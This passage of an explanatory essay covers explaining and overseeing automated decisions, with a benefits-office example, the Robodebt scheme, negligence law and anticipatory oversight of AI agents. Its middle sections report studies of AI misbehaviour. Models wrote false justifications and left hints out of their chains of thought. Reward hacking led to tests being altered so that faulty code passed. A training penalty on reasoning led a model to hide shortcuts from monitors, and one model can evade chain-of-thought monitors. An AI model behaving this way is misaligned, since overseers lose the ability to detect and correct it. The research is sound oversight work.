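The changes of address raise the score by 6.5 points if the analyst adds them before the income difference and by 37.7 if she adds them afterwards, an average of about 22. Averaging the same way gives about 49 points for the income difference, and the two averages add up to the whole rise from 1.8 to 73.1.

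These figures depend on the analyst's choice to compare the farm worker with someone who has not moved and whose records match. If she had instead chosen another seasonal worker who had moved twice and whose records matched, the changes of address would get no points and the income difference would get about 65. Both results are correct, but a reviewer who sees only one may not realise that the analyst had a choice.

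A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. Two equally true examples are "Had your tax record matched your declared income, your score would have been 8" and "Had you moved once instead of twice, your score would have been 55." The farm worker can act on the first by sending a payslip, but she can't undo a past move. Lima and colleagues point out that whoever designs the explanation decides which information people receive. They also cite the objection that some counterfactuals make little sense because they require changing a fixed social category, such as ethnicity.

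### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually produced the output, even if the output is wrong. "Income differs from the tax record" is a faithful explanation of the farm worker's flag, although the record is out of date. An explanation can also be persuasive without being faithful.

The office can test faithfulness as it tested tracking, by changing one fact at a time and checking whether the score responds as the explanation implies. It should also change facts that the explanation leaves out, because a large effect from one of them would mean the explanation is incomplete. This test is easy to run on the office's formula but harder on a model that works on images. Lima and colleagues report Cynthia Rudin's criticism of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that mattered most to a classification. Even a map that marks the correct part may not tell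 people what the model did with it.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is easier to read than a list of weights. But the model generates it in the same way as the rest of its output, so it may leave out something that affected the answer. The OpenAI paper *CoT Monitoring* treats a chain of thought as fully faithful if it captures the model's underlying reasoning without omitting significant parts.

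In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by adding hints about the answer to exam questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for wrong answers that followed the hints, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

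These models are now old, and the test may have been too strict. Exame also reports a 2026 paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. An incomplete chain of thought can also be useful. During a training run of one of OpenAI's reasoning models, *CoT Monitoring* found that a second model caught far more misbehaviour when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and outputs.

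### When training penalises the explanation

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes the model finds a shortcut that gets a high score without doing the task properly, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes. Researchers call this reward hacking.

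In October 2026, Google described a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run did not contribute to any model in Google's products. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. By the end of the run, terms associated with hacking appeared 61% less often, but signs of hacking in the solutions themselves were 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

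Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a set of tasks at the start, and the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of hacking.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The model took more shortcuts than before, and the number that nobody could find by reading its reasoning roughly quadrupled. Someone who monitored the model by counting the shortcuts it mentioned would still think its conduct had improved by about 10%, and someone who counted suspicious words would think it had improved by much more.

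The model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning either by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of the text. Giving up the shortcut also means losing the reward it earns, so training tends to favour leaving it out of the text. Similarly, if an office marked reviewers down for writing "outdated tax record" in their notes, they would stop writing the phrase, but the records would still be outdated.

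Google compared this run with a similar one in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that second run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, since a model may learn more of them during training anyway.

The result confirms an earlier warning from OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which reported that penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and led models to hide their intent. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* reports that studies disagree on how far reinforcement learning in general damages written reasoning. Google's stated policy, quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, is to avoid training directly against the monitors that read this reasoning.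 The same review observes that Gemini 4 Argon can often evade such monitors when it has a motive, but that doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

Training can also make explanations more informative. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first trained a model to acknowledge when a cue in the question had influenced it, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. They then used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers that followed such cues. After both rounds, 6% of the model's responses followed a cue without disclosing it, compared with 88% for a model that skipped the first round. The gain came mainly from disclosure, as the model acknowledged the influence of cues up to 94% of the time. It could still follow them to wrong answers, but a monitor was much more likely to detect this.

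### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) asked people to act as hiring managers and choose one candidate from each of a series of pairs. Each participant made 20 choices alone, 20 with advice from what they believed was an AI assistant, and 20 more alone. In each round, 14 of the 20 pairs consisted of a man and a woman. The assistant always recommended the man in these pairs for half of the participants, and always the woman for the other half. Some participants saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a counterfactual, such as "If candidate B's Education had been higher, I would have recommended candidate B."

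Kuhl and Bush analysed the answers of 294 people, after excluding participants whose answers were careless or contradictory. Participants followed the advice about 70% of the time when the candidates had similar qualifications, and the counterfactuals did not significantly change that rate. Only eight people noted any systematic bias in the recommendations.

The explanations were also false. In a mixed pair, the assistant's choice depended entirely on gender, so a better education would not have changed it. Kuhl and Bush's program just looked for a quality on which the rejected candidate had scored lower. A participant could not discover this from a single pair, because the rejected candidate did have the lower score. An auditor who tallied the recommendations would have seen the assistant choose the same gender 14 times out of 14. An assistant equally likely to favour a man or a woman in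 each pair would do that about once in 8,000 times.

When participants chose alone again in the last round, those who had seen no explanations shifted towards the gender that the assistant had favoured, while those who had seen counterfactuals shifted away from it. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations may have provoked a reaction against the advice, but they warn that this could replace one bias with another. Their analysis of the shift covers only 130 people, so it needs repeating.

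The experiment does not directly measure how well people reject wrong advice, since many pairs had no clearly better candidate. Kuhl and Bush cite a clinical study by Lee and Chew that comes closer to measuring this. Participants over-relied on the AI 21% less often when they saw counterfactuals than when they saw scores for each input's influence. Kuhl and Bush also cite a study by Papenmeier and colleagues, in which faithful explanations increased trust only when the model was highly accurate. Useful explanations should have this effect, because people should not trust a poor model more merely because it comes with explanations.

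AI reviewers can also rely too much on explanations. In a simulated security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of an earlier model's actions. According to Exame, it missed 19% of the records that contained a violation, and 51% when it also saw the earlier model's full written reasoning. OpenAI's documentation does not give the number of records or explain the difference. One possible reason is that models from the same family share blind spots, which the institute raised as a general risk. *CoT Monitoring* found the opposite result, so access to reasoning can help a great deal in some tests and do harm in others.

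The benefits office can judge an explanation by the same two dismissal rates it uses to judge the reviewer. The table shows how two hypothetical explanations might affect the careful reviewer's work, using the costs from earlier.

| What she sees | Mistaken flags dismissed | Correct flags dismissed | Agreement with the model | Change in monthly value (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 60% | 10% | 60% | – |
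| The date of the tax record | 80% | 10% | 48% | +24,000 |
| A fluent paragraph about "elevated risk" | 40% | 5% | 74% | −18,000 |

A manager who judged explanations by how often the reviewer agreed with the model would choose the fluent paragraph. The office can avoid this mistake by planting errors and measuring each dismissal rate with and without the explanation.

The evidence is too mixed to recommend one method for every decision. But explanations are most likely to reduce over-reliance when they are faithful and point people to something they can check with less work than redoing the whole decision. A reviewer can compare two dates in seconds, but checking a claim about "elevated risk" would mean investigating the file from scratch, which a busy reviewer will seldom do. Neither kind of explanation helps much against a bias that appears only across many cases.

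### When explanations shift the blame

Lima and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations can make the wrong parties seem responsible, including the algorithm. They draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that blame is a response to someone's reasons for acting. If a program appears to give reasons, it may therefore look like something people can blame. It may also seem more capable and its actions more intentional, and psychologists have found that people assign more blame to those who seem more capable and for acts that seem more intentional. In earlier experiments, people blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges.

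Their second worry is about the people affected by the decisions. Supporters of counterfactuals hoped to help these people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better result next time. Lima and colleagues reply that counterfactuals often give people only an illusion of control. Telling a loan applicant that she lacks collateral does not help her get any. But once she has the explanation, others may think she could have avoided the refusal. Lima and colleagues think developers could exploit both effects by stressing the part that the algorithm or the applicant played and saying little about their own.

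Lima and colleagues accept that courts can hold developers liable regardless of whom the public blames, but they think a law that differs greatly from public opinion might slow the adoption of useful systems. Other philosophers propose that developers accept responsibility in advance, regardless of what a system can explain. Lima and colleagues doubt that developers would do enough of this voluntarily, so they favour binding regulation.

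One could also reply that people without an explanation have even less control, because they do not know what to contest. Lima and colleagues do not dispute this, since they regard explainable systems as necessary, so their argument is better read as a warning about what explanations contain. If the office wrote to the farm worker, "Had you moved once instead of twice, we would have kept paying you", the explanation would be faithful, but it would make the stopped payment sound like her doing and give her no grounds for appeal. "Our tax record covers March" would instead point to a fault that the office can correct.

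It is not known how much explanations shift blame. Lima and colleagues infer the effect by combining separate findings about reasons, intention and blame, but their practical advice does not depend on how large the effect is. They recommend choosing readable models over post-hoc explanations where possible, avoiding language that presents the program as the decision-maker, and testing explanations on the people who will receive them. The office could show its letter to a few claimants and ask who they think made the mistake and what they would send in reply.

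### The legal right to an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria to refuse a customer a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. Dun & Bradstreet did not give her meaningful information about how it had reached the result. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on the case in February 2025.

According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, an organisation must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their personal data it used and how. Because of the word "actually", the explanation must in effect be faithful. A plausible reason that played no part in the result, like those in Kuhl and Bush's experiment, would not be enough.

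A faithful explanation must also be sufficiently concise and intelligible. The court held that handing over an algorithm does not meet this standard, and Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that neither does a complex formula or a detailed list of every step. The benefits office could not meet its duty by sending the farm worker the equation for z. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to give people a counterfactual, which tells them how far different data would have changed the result, but did not make this compulsory.

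Companies sometimes refuse to explain a score because they consider their method a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot, as a general rule, deny access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, published by datenschutz notizen, identifies section 4(6) of Austria's data protection act as the provision that broke this rule.

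As datenschutz notizen explains, this right to an explanation is tied to the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Under *SCHUFA*, those rules cover scores that largely determine a result. But if the benefits reviewer judges each flag for herself, the farm worker's case probably falls outside the rules. Better human review could therefore weaken the worker's right to learn what the model did.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills much of this gap. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if a person makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses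 includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86, but a 2026 amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems of this kind until 2 December 2027. Since Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, the farm worker probably cannot rely on it before then. The office can still send her the letter now, because it already holds every fact the letter contains. If she replied with a payslip, it would correct this month's mistake and give the analysts another example of an outdated record.

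## Foreseeing problems when monitoring and explanation decline

A payslip is enough to correct one payment, but an analyst who understands why the model flagged the farm worker can also expect the same mistake to affect other seasonal workers next summer. The central argument about these arrangements is that people lose this foresight, along with their control, once they can no longer monitor an algorithm's decisions or explain them.

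### The argument in steps

1. People choose the goal, the data and the model, but the algorithm produces each decision.
2. Since they do not make the decisions, they can learn that one was wrong only by monitoring the results.
3. Results do not show why a decision was wrong, so people can learn the cause only from an explanation.
4. To correct an error, people must first notice it, which takes monitoring.
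5. To anticipate a new kind of error, they must know what causes errors, which takes explanation.
6. As decisions multiply and models become more complex, people can monitor and explain fewer of them.
7. People therefore lose control and foresight together.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) restates Matthias's responsibility gap as a dilemma in which society must either give up machines that learn or accept that nobody is responsible for what they do. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, a Blog of the APA post by the philosopher Trystan Goetze, links the decline of monitoring and explanation to the two usual conditions for responsibility, control and knowledge. Nobody meets the control condition if no person has to approve a decision, and nobody meets the knowledge condition if the system's decisions are unpredictable.

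The engineer Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, published in 1995, supports the link between explanation and foresight. Endsley distinguished three levels of awareness, each building on the one before: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A pilot may see the fuel gauge dropping, understand that a tank is leaking, and realise that the plane will not reach its destination. Monitoring helps people perceive an algorithm's errors, and an explanation helps them understand those errors well enough to predict what will happen next. The explanation can be partial, since the pilot can make her prediction from a rough picture of the aircraft without knowing how the gauge or every other part works.

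### A new allowance and a planned supplement

Suppose the government introduces a child allowance, and the benefits office's monthly flags rise from 500 to 900. Monitoring shows the rise at once, but not its cause. More people might be making false claims, or a housing shortage might have forced more claimants to move.

An analyst changes one fact at a time in a newly flagged file. When she removes the allowance from the tax record, the score drops from 73 to 8. The government pays the allowance through the tax system, so it appears as income in the tax record, but claimants who follow the instructions on the benefits form do not declare it. The model treats the difference between the two figures as undeclared income. Of the 4,000 claimants who receive the allowance, 400 have also moved at least twice this year, which takes them over the threshold.

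The model catches no more wrong payments than before, so only 22% of its flags are now right, down from 40%. The careful reviewer has just over nine minutes for each file. Even if she still dismisses 60% of the mistaken flags, the office stops 280 valid claims that month instead of 120.

The government also plans to pay a housing supplement in the same way. Because the analyst knows what caused the fault, they can predict that the supplement will produce it again on a larger scale. People tend to apply for the supplement after moving, so 600 of the 2,000 likely recipients have moved at least twice.

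| What the office knows | What it can do now | What it can expect from the supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Flags have risen to 900 | Raise the threshold to 80, and miss 70 more wrong payments | Nothing in particular |
| The new mistakes all concern people with the allowance | Check those files separately | Perhaps some trouble |
| The model treats the allowance as undeclared income | Subtract the allowance before comparing incomes | About 600 more mistaken flags, unless it subtracts the supplement too |

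### Objections to the argument

The office could have suspected the supplement without any explanation of the model, because the mistakes clustered among people with the allowance. Outcome statistics can therefore give some warning by themselves. They work best while the future resembles the past, and they cannot reveal a fault that has not yet affected anyone. They can also arrive late, since an appeal against a June decision may not succeed until autumn. Also, a manager who suspects the supplement is already guessing that the mistakes occur because the model handles new payments badly.

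A more damaging objection is that people can experiment on an algorithm. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein (2018), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argued that this can make discrimination by an algorithm easier to detect than discrimination by a person. If an investigator asks a caseworker whether she would still have stopped a claimant's payment had the claimant moved less often, her answer may be sincere but wrong, and the investigator cannot put her back in the same position to check. With an algorithm, the investigator can run the same case again with that one fact changed. Kleinberg and colleagues argued that this advantage depends on rules requiring organisations to keep their data and models open to inspection.

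The office could have used this method before the government paid anybody the allowance. It would have found the 400 extra flags by adding the allowance to one month of old claims and scoring them again, even if nobody could understand the model. People can discover a new kind of error this way before it does harm, without an explanation of any earlier error. But somebody has to think of adding the allowance, which is easier if they know roughly what information the model uses. They also need access to the model, which a supplier may refuse.

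Human judgement is opaque too. Caseworkers often cannot say exactly why they doubted a claimant, yet offices control their work reasonably well through supervision, appeals and comparisons between colleagues. This is a good argument against requiring an explanation of every score. It is less reassuring about whether offices can foresee a model's problems, because people's mistakes tend to vary more. One model makes the same mistake 400 times, whereas if ten caseworkers handled the claims with the allowance, some would probably treat it correctly and their disagreement would expose the problem.

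People can also set limits beforehand, such as a maximum of 600 flags a month without a manager's approval. Such a limit contains the damage even if nobody foresaw the cause.

A weaker form of the argument holds. To keep control, people must be able to find out how often the system is wrong, which a random sample can show, and to test it on cases they choose. They do not have to follow or explain individual decisions. If they can neither measure errors nor run their own tests, they lose both control and foresight. Claimants are usually in this position, as is an office whose supplier will not let it test the model. One fault can also damage monitoring and explanation at once, as in Google's training accident, where the model's reasoning contained fewer mentions of shortcuts while its work showed more signs of them.

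The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that people who can see and explain a problem will act on it. In Australia, many people saw and explained the problem with an automated system, but the government kept using it for years.

### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The system, which did not use machine learning, took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that this method assumes stable earnings, which many people on benefits do not have. Students are one example, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

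Suppose a student earned 13,000 Australian dollars in one half of the year and nothing in the other half, when she claimed benefits and correctly reported no income. Her income averaged over the year is 500 dollars a fortnight, so the system would calculate that she had failed to report 500 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. If each dollar of income reduced her benefit by 50 cents, the system would bill her for 3,250 dollars, although she owed nothing.

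The system first sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the income figures. If the person could not account for the difference, the system treated the average as correct and issued a debt. In the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021) noted that people often had great difficulty producing payslips from years earlier. According to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, the automated letters did not explain the basis of the debts, so people could not tell whether the debts were wrong.

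Staff had traditionally investigated such discrepancies and contacted the people concerned. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) quotes the later public inquiry's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" when the automated system calculated debts and notified people of them.

The government unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and recovered about 751 million from 381,000 of them (Beach, 2026). *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) also quotes long passages from the inquiry's report. Together with the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) and Murphy's judgment, *Prygodicz* shows how many warnings the government received.

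| When | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers and policy staff at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might conflict with the law and produce wrong debts | The proposal that Cabinet approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging |
| Late 2016 | Critics said the debts were inaccurate and possibly unlawful | The Department of Human Services, which ran the system, paused it in January 2017 |
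| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the system | An official misled the Ombudsman, who concluded in April that the system followed the law, and it resumed |
| By May 2017 | A tribunal had rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in about 29 decisions | The government neither followed these decisions nor appealed to a court |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law | The government stopped relying on averages alone in November |

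The tribunal's warnings continued. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the inquiry counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that debts based on averaging were accurate, and 114 in which it accepted averaging in the circumstances.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*, its report called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism" that was "neither fair nor legal". In passages that Beach quotes, the report says that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017. It also says that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison knew the department had recently said the plan needed new legislation, but did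 not ask why the Cabinet proposal said the opposite. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by a financial regulator, quotes Holmes's dismay that the Ombudsman, the tribunal and two other oversight bodies had not hindered the scheme.

In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared four others, including Morrison. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because key admissions they had made were not admissible in a criminal court.

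The government had promised in 2020 to refund the money it had recovered, and in 2021 it settled a class action for 112 million dollars. In June 2026, Beach approved a further settlement of up to 548.5 million, of which 475 million is for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs.

### Whether the failure was technical or organisational

Murray and colleagues observe that the algorithm's simplicity made its harms entirely predictable. Anyone who tried the calculation on a student's income could have found the fault, and officials had identified it before the system existed. Robodebt's failure was therefore mainly organisational. The people who understood the problem could not stop the scheme, and those who could have did not ask, were misled, or had reasons to continue. Ministers wanted savings, and the budget package that included Robodebt was meant to save $1.7 billion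 over five years.

The design also weakened monitoring. A caseworker who examined the student's file might have noticed that she had worked for only half the year, and the student could have pointed this out herself if she had understood the calculation. The government chose to remove both chances to catch the error, although the technology did not require it to.

Robodebt shows that an explainable rule is not enough, but explanations still help. If the government had used an opaque model, the lawyers would have found it harder to compare its method with the law, and officials could more plausibly have said that nobody knew. The original argument covers noticing and understanding errors but neglects the remaining part of control, the power to change a decision in time. Somebody who learns of a problem must be able to stop the system, or to reach a person who can stop it and is obliged to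 respond.

### Foreseeability in negligence law

In common-law countries, the law of negligence compensates people for harm caused by someone else's carelessness. The injured person must usually show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her a kind of damage that the law compensates. Foreseeability matters to each part. A court asks whether the defendant should have foreseen harm to someone in her position, whether the risk was foreseeable enough to call for precautions, and whether the damage was of a foreseeable kind.

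The test is what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen, so a defendant who foresaw nothing may still be liable, and failing to look can itself be the fault. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court considered two tugs that had lost their barges in a storm. Their captains did not know the storm was coming because they had no working radios to hear the forecasts. The court held the tugs' owner responsible for the lack of working radios, although the industry had no general custom of carrying them.

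The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later proposed a formula for deciding when a precaution is required. Skipping a precaution is careless if it would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose the benefits office could test for the fault by adding the allowance to old claims and scoring them again, at a cost of 1,000 euros. Each month, the fault would stop 160 more valid claims, at 400 euros each, and add 400 reviews, at 15 euros each, for a total of 70,000 euros. The test would be worth its cost if there were more than a 1.4% chance of such a fault in a single month. Courts rarely apply the formula so literally, but an office that skipped a cheap test would struggle to show that nobody could have known about the fault. Once it had recorded the cause of the first fault, it would have almost no excuse for repeating it with the housing supplement.

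However, foreseeable harm does not always create a duty of care. The Robodebt class action included a negligence claim, which Murphy thought would probably fail when assessing a settlement, without ruling on the claim. Earlier courts had held that officials owe no duty of care when making benefit decisions, partly because the law already provides a system of review. Courts are also cautious about negligence claims for purely financial loss, since liability might have no clear limit. Murphy was less persuaded by this concern because the government knew, or could find out, whom it was affecting.

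Murphy also said it should have been obvious to ministers and officials that averages were unreliable for people with irregular earnings, but there was little evidence in 2021 that they knew the system was unlawful. The royal commission later disclosed thousands of documents, and the claimants added a claim for misfeasance in public office. This requires that an official knew of, or was recklessly indifferent to, both the unlawfulness of an act and the likely harm. Beach thought the case for misfeasance became stronger from 2017, when the problems were apparent. Because the case settled, no court has decided whether there was misfeasance.

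A person whose money the government had taken could claim it back on the ground that the government had no right to it. She did not need to prove that anyone had foreseen the harm, and Murphy thought the claim had good prospects.

### Finding failures before they do harm

The benefits office can look for new kinds of failure by inventing test cases. One invented student who worked for half the year would have exposed the fault in Robodebt. The office should keep a collection of these cases, with the right answer for each, and run them all whenever it changes the model or the government changes the law. It should test the whole process, from the tax record to the letter, because the allowance caused trouble through the records, not through a change in the model.

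Developers tend to invent only the cases they already have in mind. Caseworkers and advice organisations know about others, such as a claimant with two employers or one who receives back pay. The royal commission recommended that the benefits agency consult frontline staff while designing new programs, and consult advocacy groups before changing the benefits system.

A trial alongside the old process can show how common a fault is, which invented cases cannot. For a month, the new version scores every real claim while the existing process still decides which payments stop, so nobody loses a payment because of the new version. Staff then investigate the claims on which the two differ. If the new version produced 400 extra flags, staff might check a random 50 and find that all 50 claims were valid. The office could then be 95% confident that no more than about 6% of the extra flags were right.

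Such a trial cannot show how people respond to the new decisions, because the decisions do not take effect. Claimants may misunderstand the letter, and the reviewer may trust the new scores too much. The office can find out through a staged release, starting with a random 5% of claims. These 500 claims would normally produce about 25 flags a month. With the allowance fault they would produce about 45, a rise too large to be likely by chance. The careful reviewer would stop about eight extra valid claims in this stage, compared with 160 in a full release. Robodebt also began with a pilot, so a small start offers little protection unless someone checks whether the decisions are right and can halt the expansion.

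After a failure, an incident record can help staff anticipate related ones. The most useful entry is the assumption that proved false, because other changes may violate it too.

| Question | Entry for the child allowance |
|---|---|
| What happened? | Flags rose from 500 to 900, and the office stopped about 160 more valid claims than usual |
| How did staff notice? | From the monthly count of flags |
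| What caused it? | The tax record includes the allowance, but claimants rightly leave it off the form |
| Which assumption was false? | Any income missing from the form is undeclared income |
| What else could break it? | The housing supplement, tax refunds and back pay |
| Who must act, and when? | The data manager, before the first supplement payment |

The record should include successful appeals and near misses, such as mistaken flags that the reviewer dismissed. An official who treats each appeal as a single claimant's problem will not see that 29 tribunal decisions reject the same calculation. The royal commission recommended that both departments have a system for identifying tribunal decisions that raise significant issues and reporting them to senior officials. It also recommended that they document the assumptions behind their plans for recovering money, which would let staff compare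 those assumptions with later incidents.

Finally, the office should write stopping rules before release, when nobody yet has results to defend. Chance alone would rarely take the monthly total above about 570 flags, so the office could require a named manager to suspend new stops at 600 until somebody finds the cause. It could also require suspension if, say, fewer than 30% of a random sample of flags prove right, because a fault can replace correct flags with wrong ones without changing the total.

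The rules should also specify what evidence the office needs before it restarts a paused system. The Department of Human Services paused Robodebt in January 2017 to improve how it operated. The system resumed after the Ombudsman reached a favourable conclusion, and it still used averaging. A better rule would have required the department to show that the debts in a random sample were actually owed, and to give the Ombudsman every piece of legal advice it held.

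## Setting limits in advance for AI agents

A rule such as "suspend new stops at 600 flags" suits the benefits model because the model only scores claims. An AI agent plans and carries out many steps toward a goal, and it can do harm through a series of actions that each look reasonable.

Suppose the office uses an agent to investigate flagged claims. For each flag, the agent takes about 20 actions to fetch the tax record, write to the employer, ask the claimant for a payslip, send reminders and draft a recommendation. At 500 flags a month, that makes about 10,000 actions. If the reviewer had to approve every one, her 140 hours would allow about 50 seconds for each and leave no time to judge the claims themselves, so the office would gain almost nothing by delegating the work.

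She could look at monthly totals instead. But suppose the agent gives claimants seven days to send a payslip and recommends stopping the payment if they don't reply. No single letter is unreasonable, yet seasonal workers who are away from home often answer late. She would see this in the totals only after those workers had missed a payment.

### Immediate and distant reasons

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that both kinds of review reach their limits with agents because both react to what the agent does. It proposes that people also oversee an agent before it starts, by setting the conditions under which it may act.

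Their example is a secretary agent that manages the correspondence of a research-group leader. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a good reason, such as a clash with another appointment. Most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask after journalists and collaborators have already booked. The leader considers mentoring central to her job and would object to this pattern, but she could not have seen it in any one refusal.

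Baum and colleagues explain the problem with a distinction from the philosophers Mecacci and Santoni de Sio. Immediate ("proximal") reasons bear on a single action, like the clash in the diary. Distant ("distal") reasons are plans, values and duties that bear on many actions over time, like the leader's commitment to her students. A self-driving car may brake and merge perfectly but still not follow its driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. Such a car meets the tracking condition, described earlier, for immediate reasons but not for distant ones.

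A human secretary would learn many of the leader's distant reasons by working in the group, and the leader could ask him whether he understood why supervision mattered. Baum and colleagues doubt that people can rely on either method with an AI agent, so they think the leader must write down her reasons in a form the agent can follow.

### Rules first, inspection afterwards

The proposal builds on the work of Sheridan, who co-developed the ten-level automation scale and divided a supervisor's job into five functions: planning the task, teaching it to the computer, monitoring the computer's work, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest to do well for long, and the more an agent does by itself, the less a person can monitor it without losing the benefit of delegation. Baum and colleagues therefore move most of the supervisor's effort to planning and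 teaching before the agent acts, and to learning afterwards.

The person in charge first writes a "normative agenda", which has four kinds of content. The table shows what an agenda might contain for the secretary agent and the benefits agent.

| Content | Secretary agent | Benefits agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes, and which comes first in a conflict | Answer routine mail; put supervision ahead of press requests | Find out whether flagged claims are correct; pay correct claims on time |
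| Limits on what it may do | May schedule and decline meetings; may not send unpublished work outside the group | May write to claimants and employers; may not stop a payment |
| Values and duties to weigh | Mentoring, confidentiality, the group's reputation | Claimants need the money for rent; seasonal wages change faster than tax records |
| Conditions for asking a person | A second refusal to the same student in a month | No reply after 14 days; late replies concentrated in one group of claimants |

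The agent then works within the agenda without asking about each step. The last row involves a person again, so the proposal adds to ordinary review instead of replacing it. The leader later inspects many of the agent's actions together and revises the agenda. She might discover from the week's refusals that she had never written down the priority of supervision. She could then add it and check the following week whether the pattern had changed. She should inspect at several intervals, perhaps briefly each day and more broadly every few months. People affected by the agent, such as the students, should be able to challenge what it did.

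The first draft can be incomplete. Baum and colleagues expect most rules to have exceptions that nobody can list in full. For example, the agent may normally decline unsolicited press requests, but not when the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator. The agent is more likely to recognise an exception if the agenda records why each rule exists instead of only listing prohibitions. The agenda should also include the questions the leader has not yet decided.

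A written limit works only if something makes the agent follow it. Developers can train or instruct the agent to respond to the agenda, build checks into its decision process, or put barriers around it. The benefits office would do best to enforce "may not stop a payment" with a barrier, by giving the agent no access to the payment system. A barrier cannot make the agent take account of "claimants need the money for rent", because that depends on the agent's judgement.

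The technology must also let people express reasons, not only rules, compare the agent's record with the agenda, and put revisions into effect quickly. Baum and colleagues think current agents probably do not fully meet these requirements. They conclude that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight and cannot yet have it, organisations should postpone using them. This strict conclusion rests on a philosophical account of what control requires, not on a comparison of results with and without an agenda.

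### Four ways the arrangement can fail

Baum and colleagues name four failures: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. Their definitions are general, but the secretary agent can illustrate all four if the leader wants to keep unpublished manuscripts confidential.

In a specification failure, the agenda is incomplete or unsuitable. The leader writes "share papers with colleagues who ask" and forgets to exclude unpublished ones. The agent follows her instruction and sends a manuscript to a rival group.

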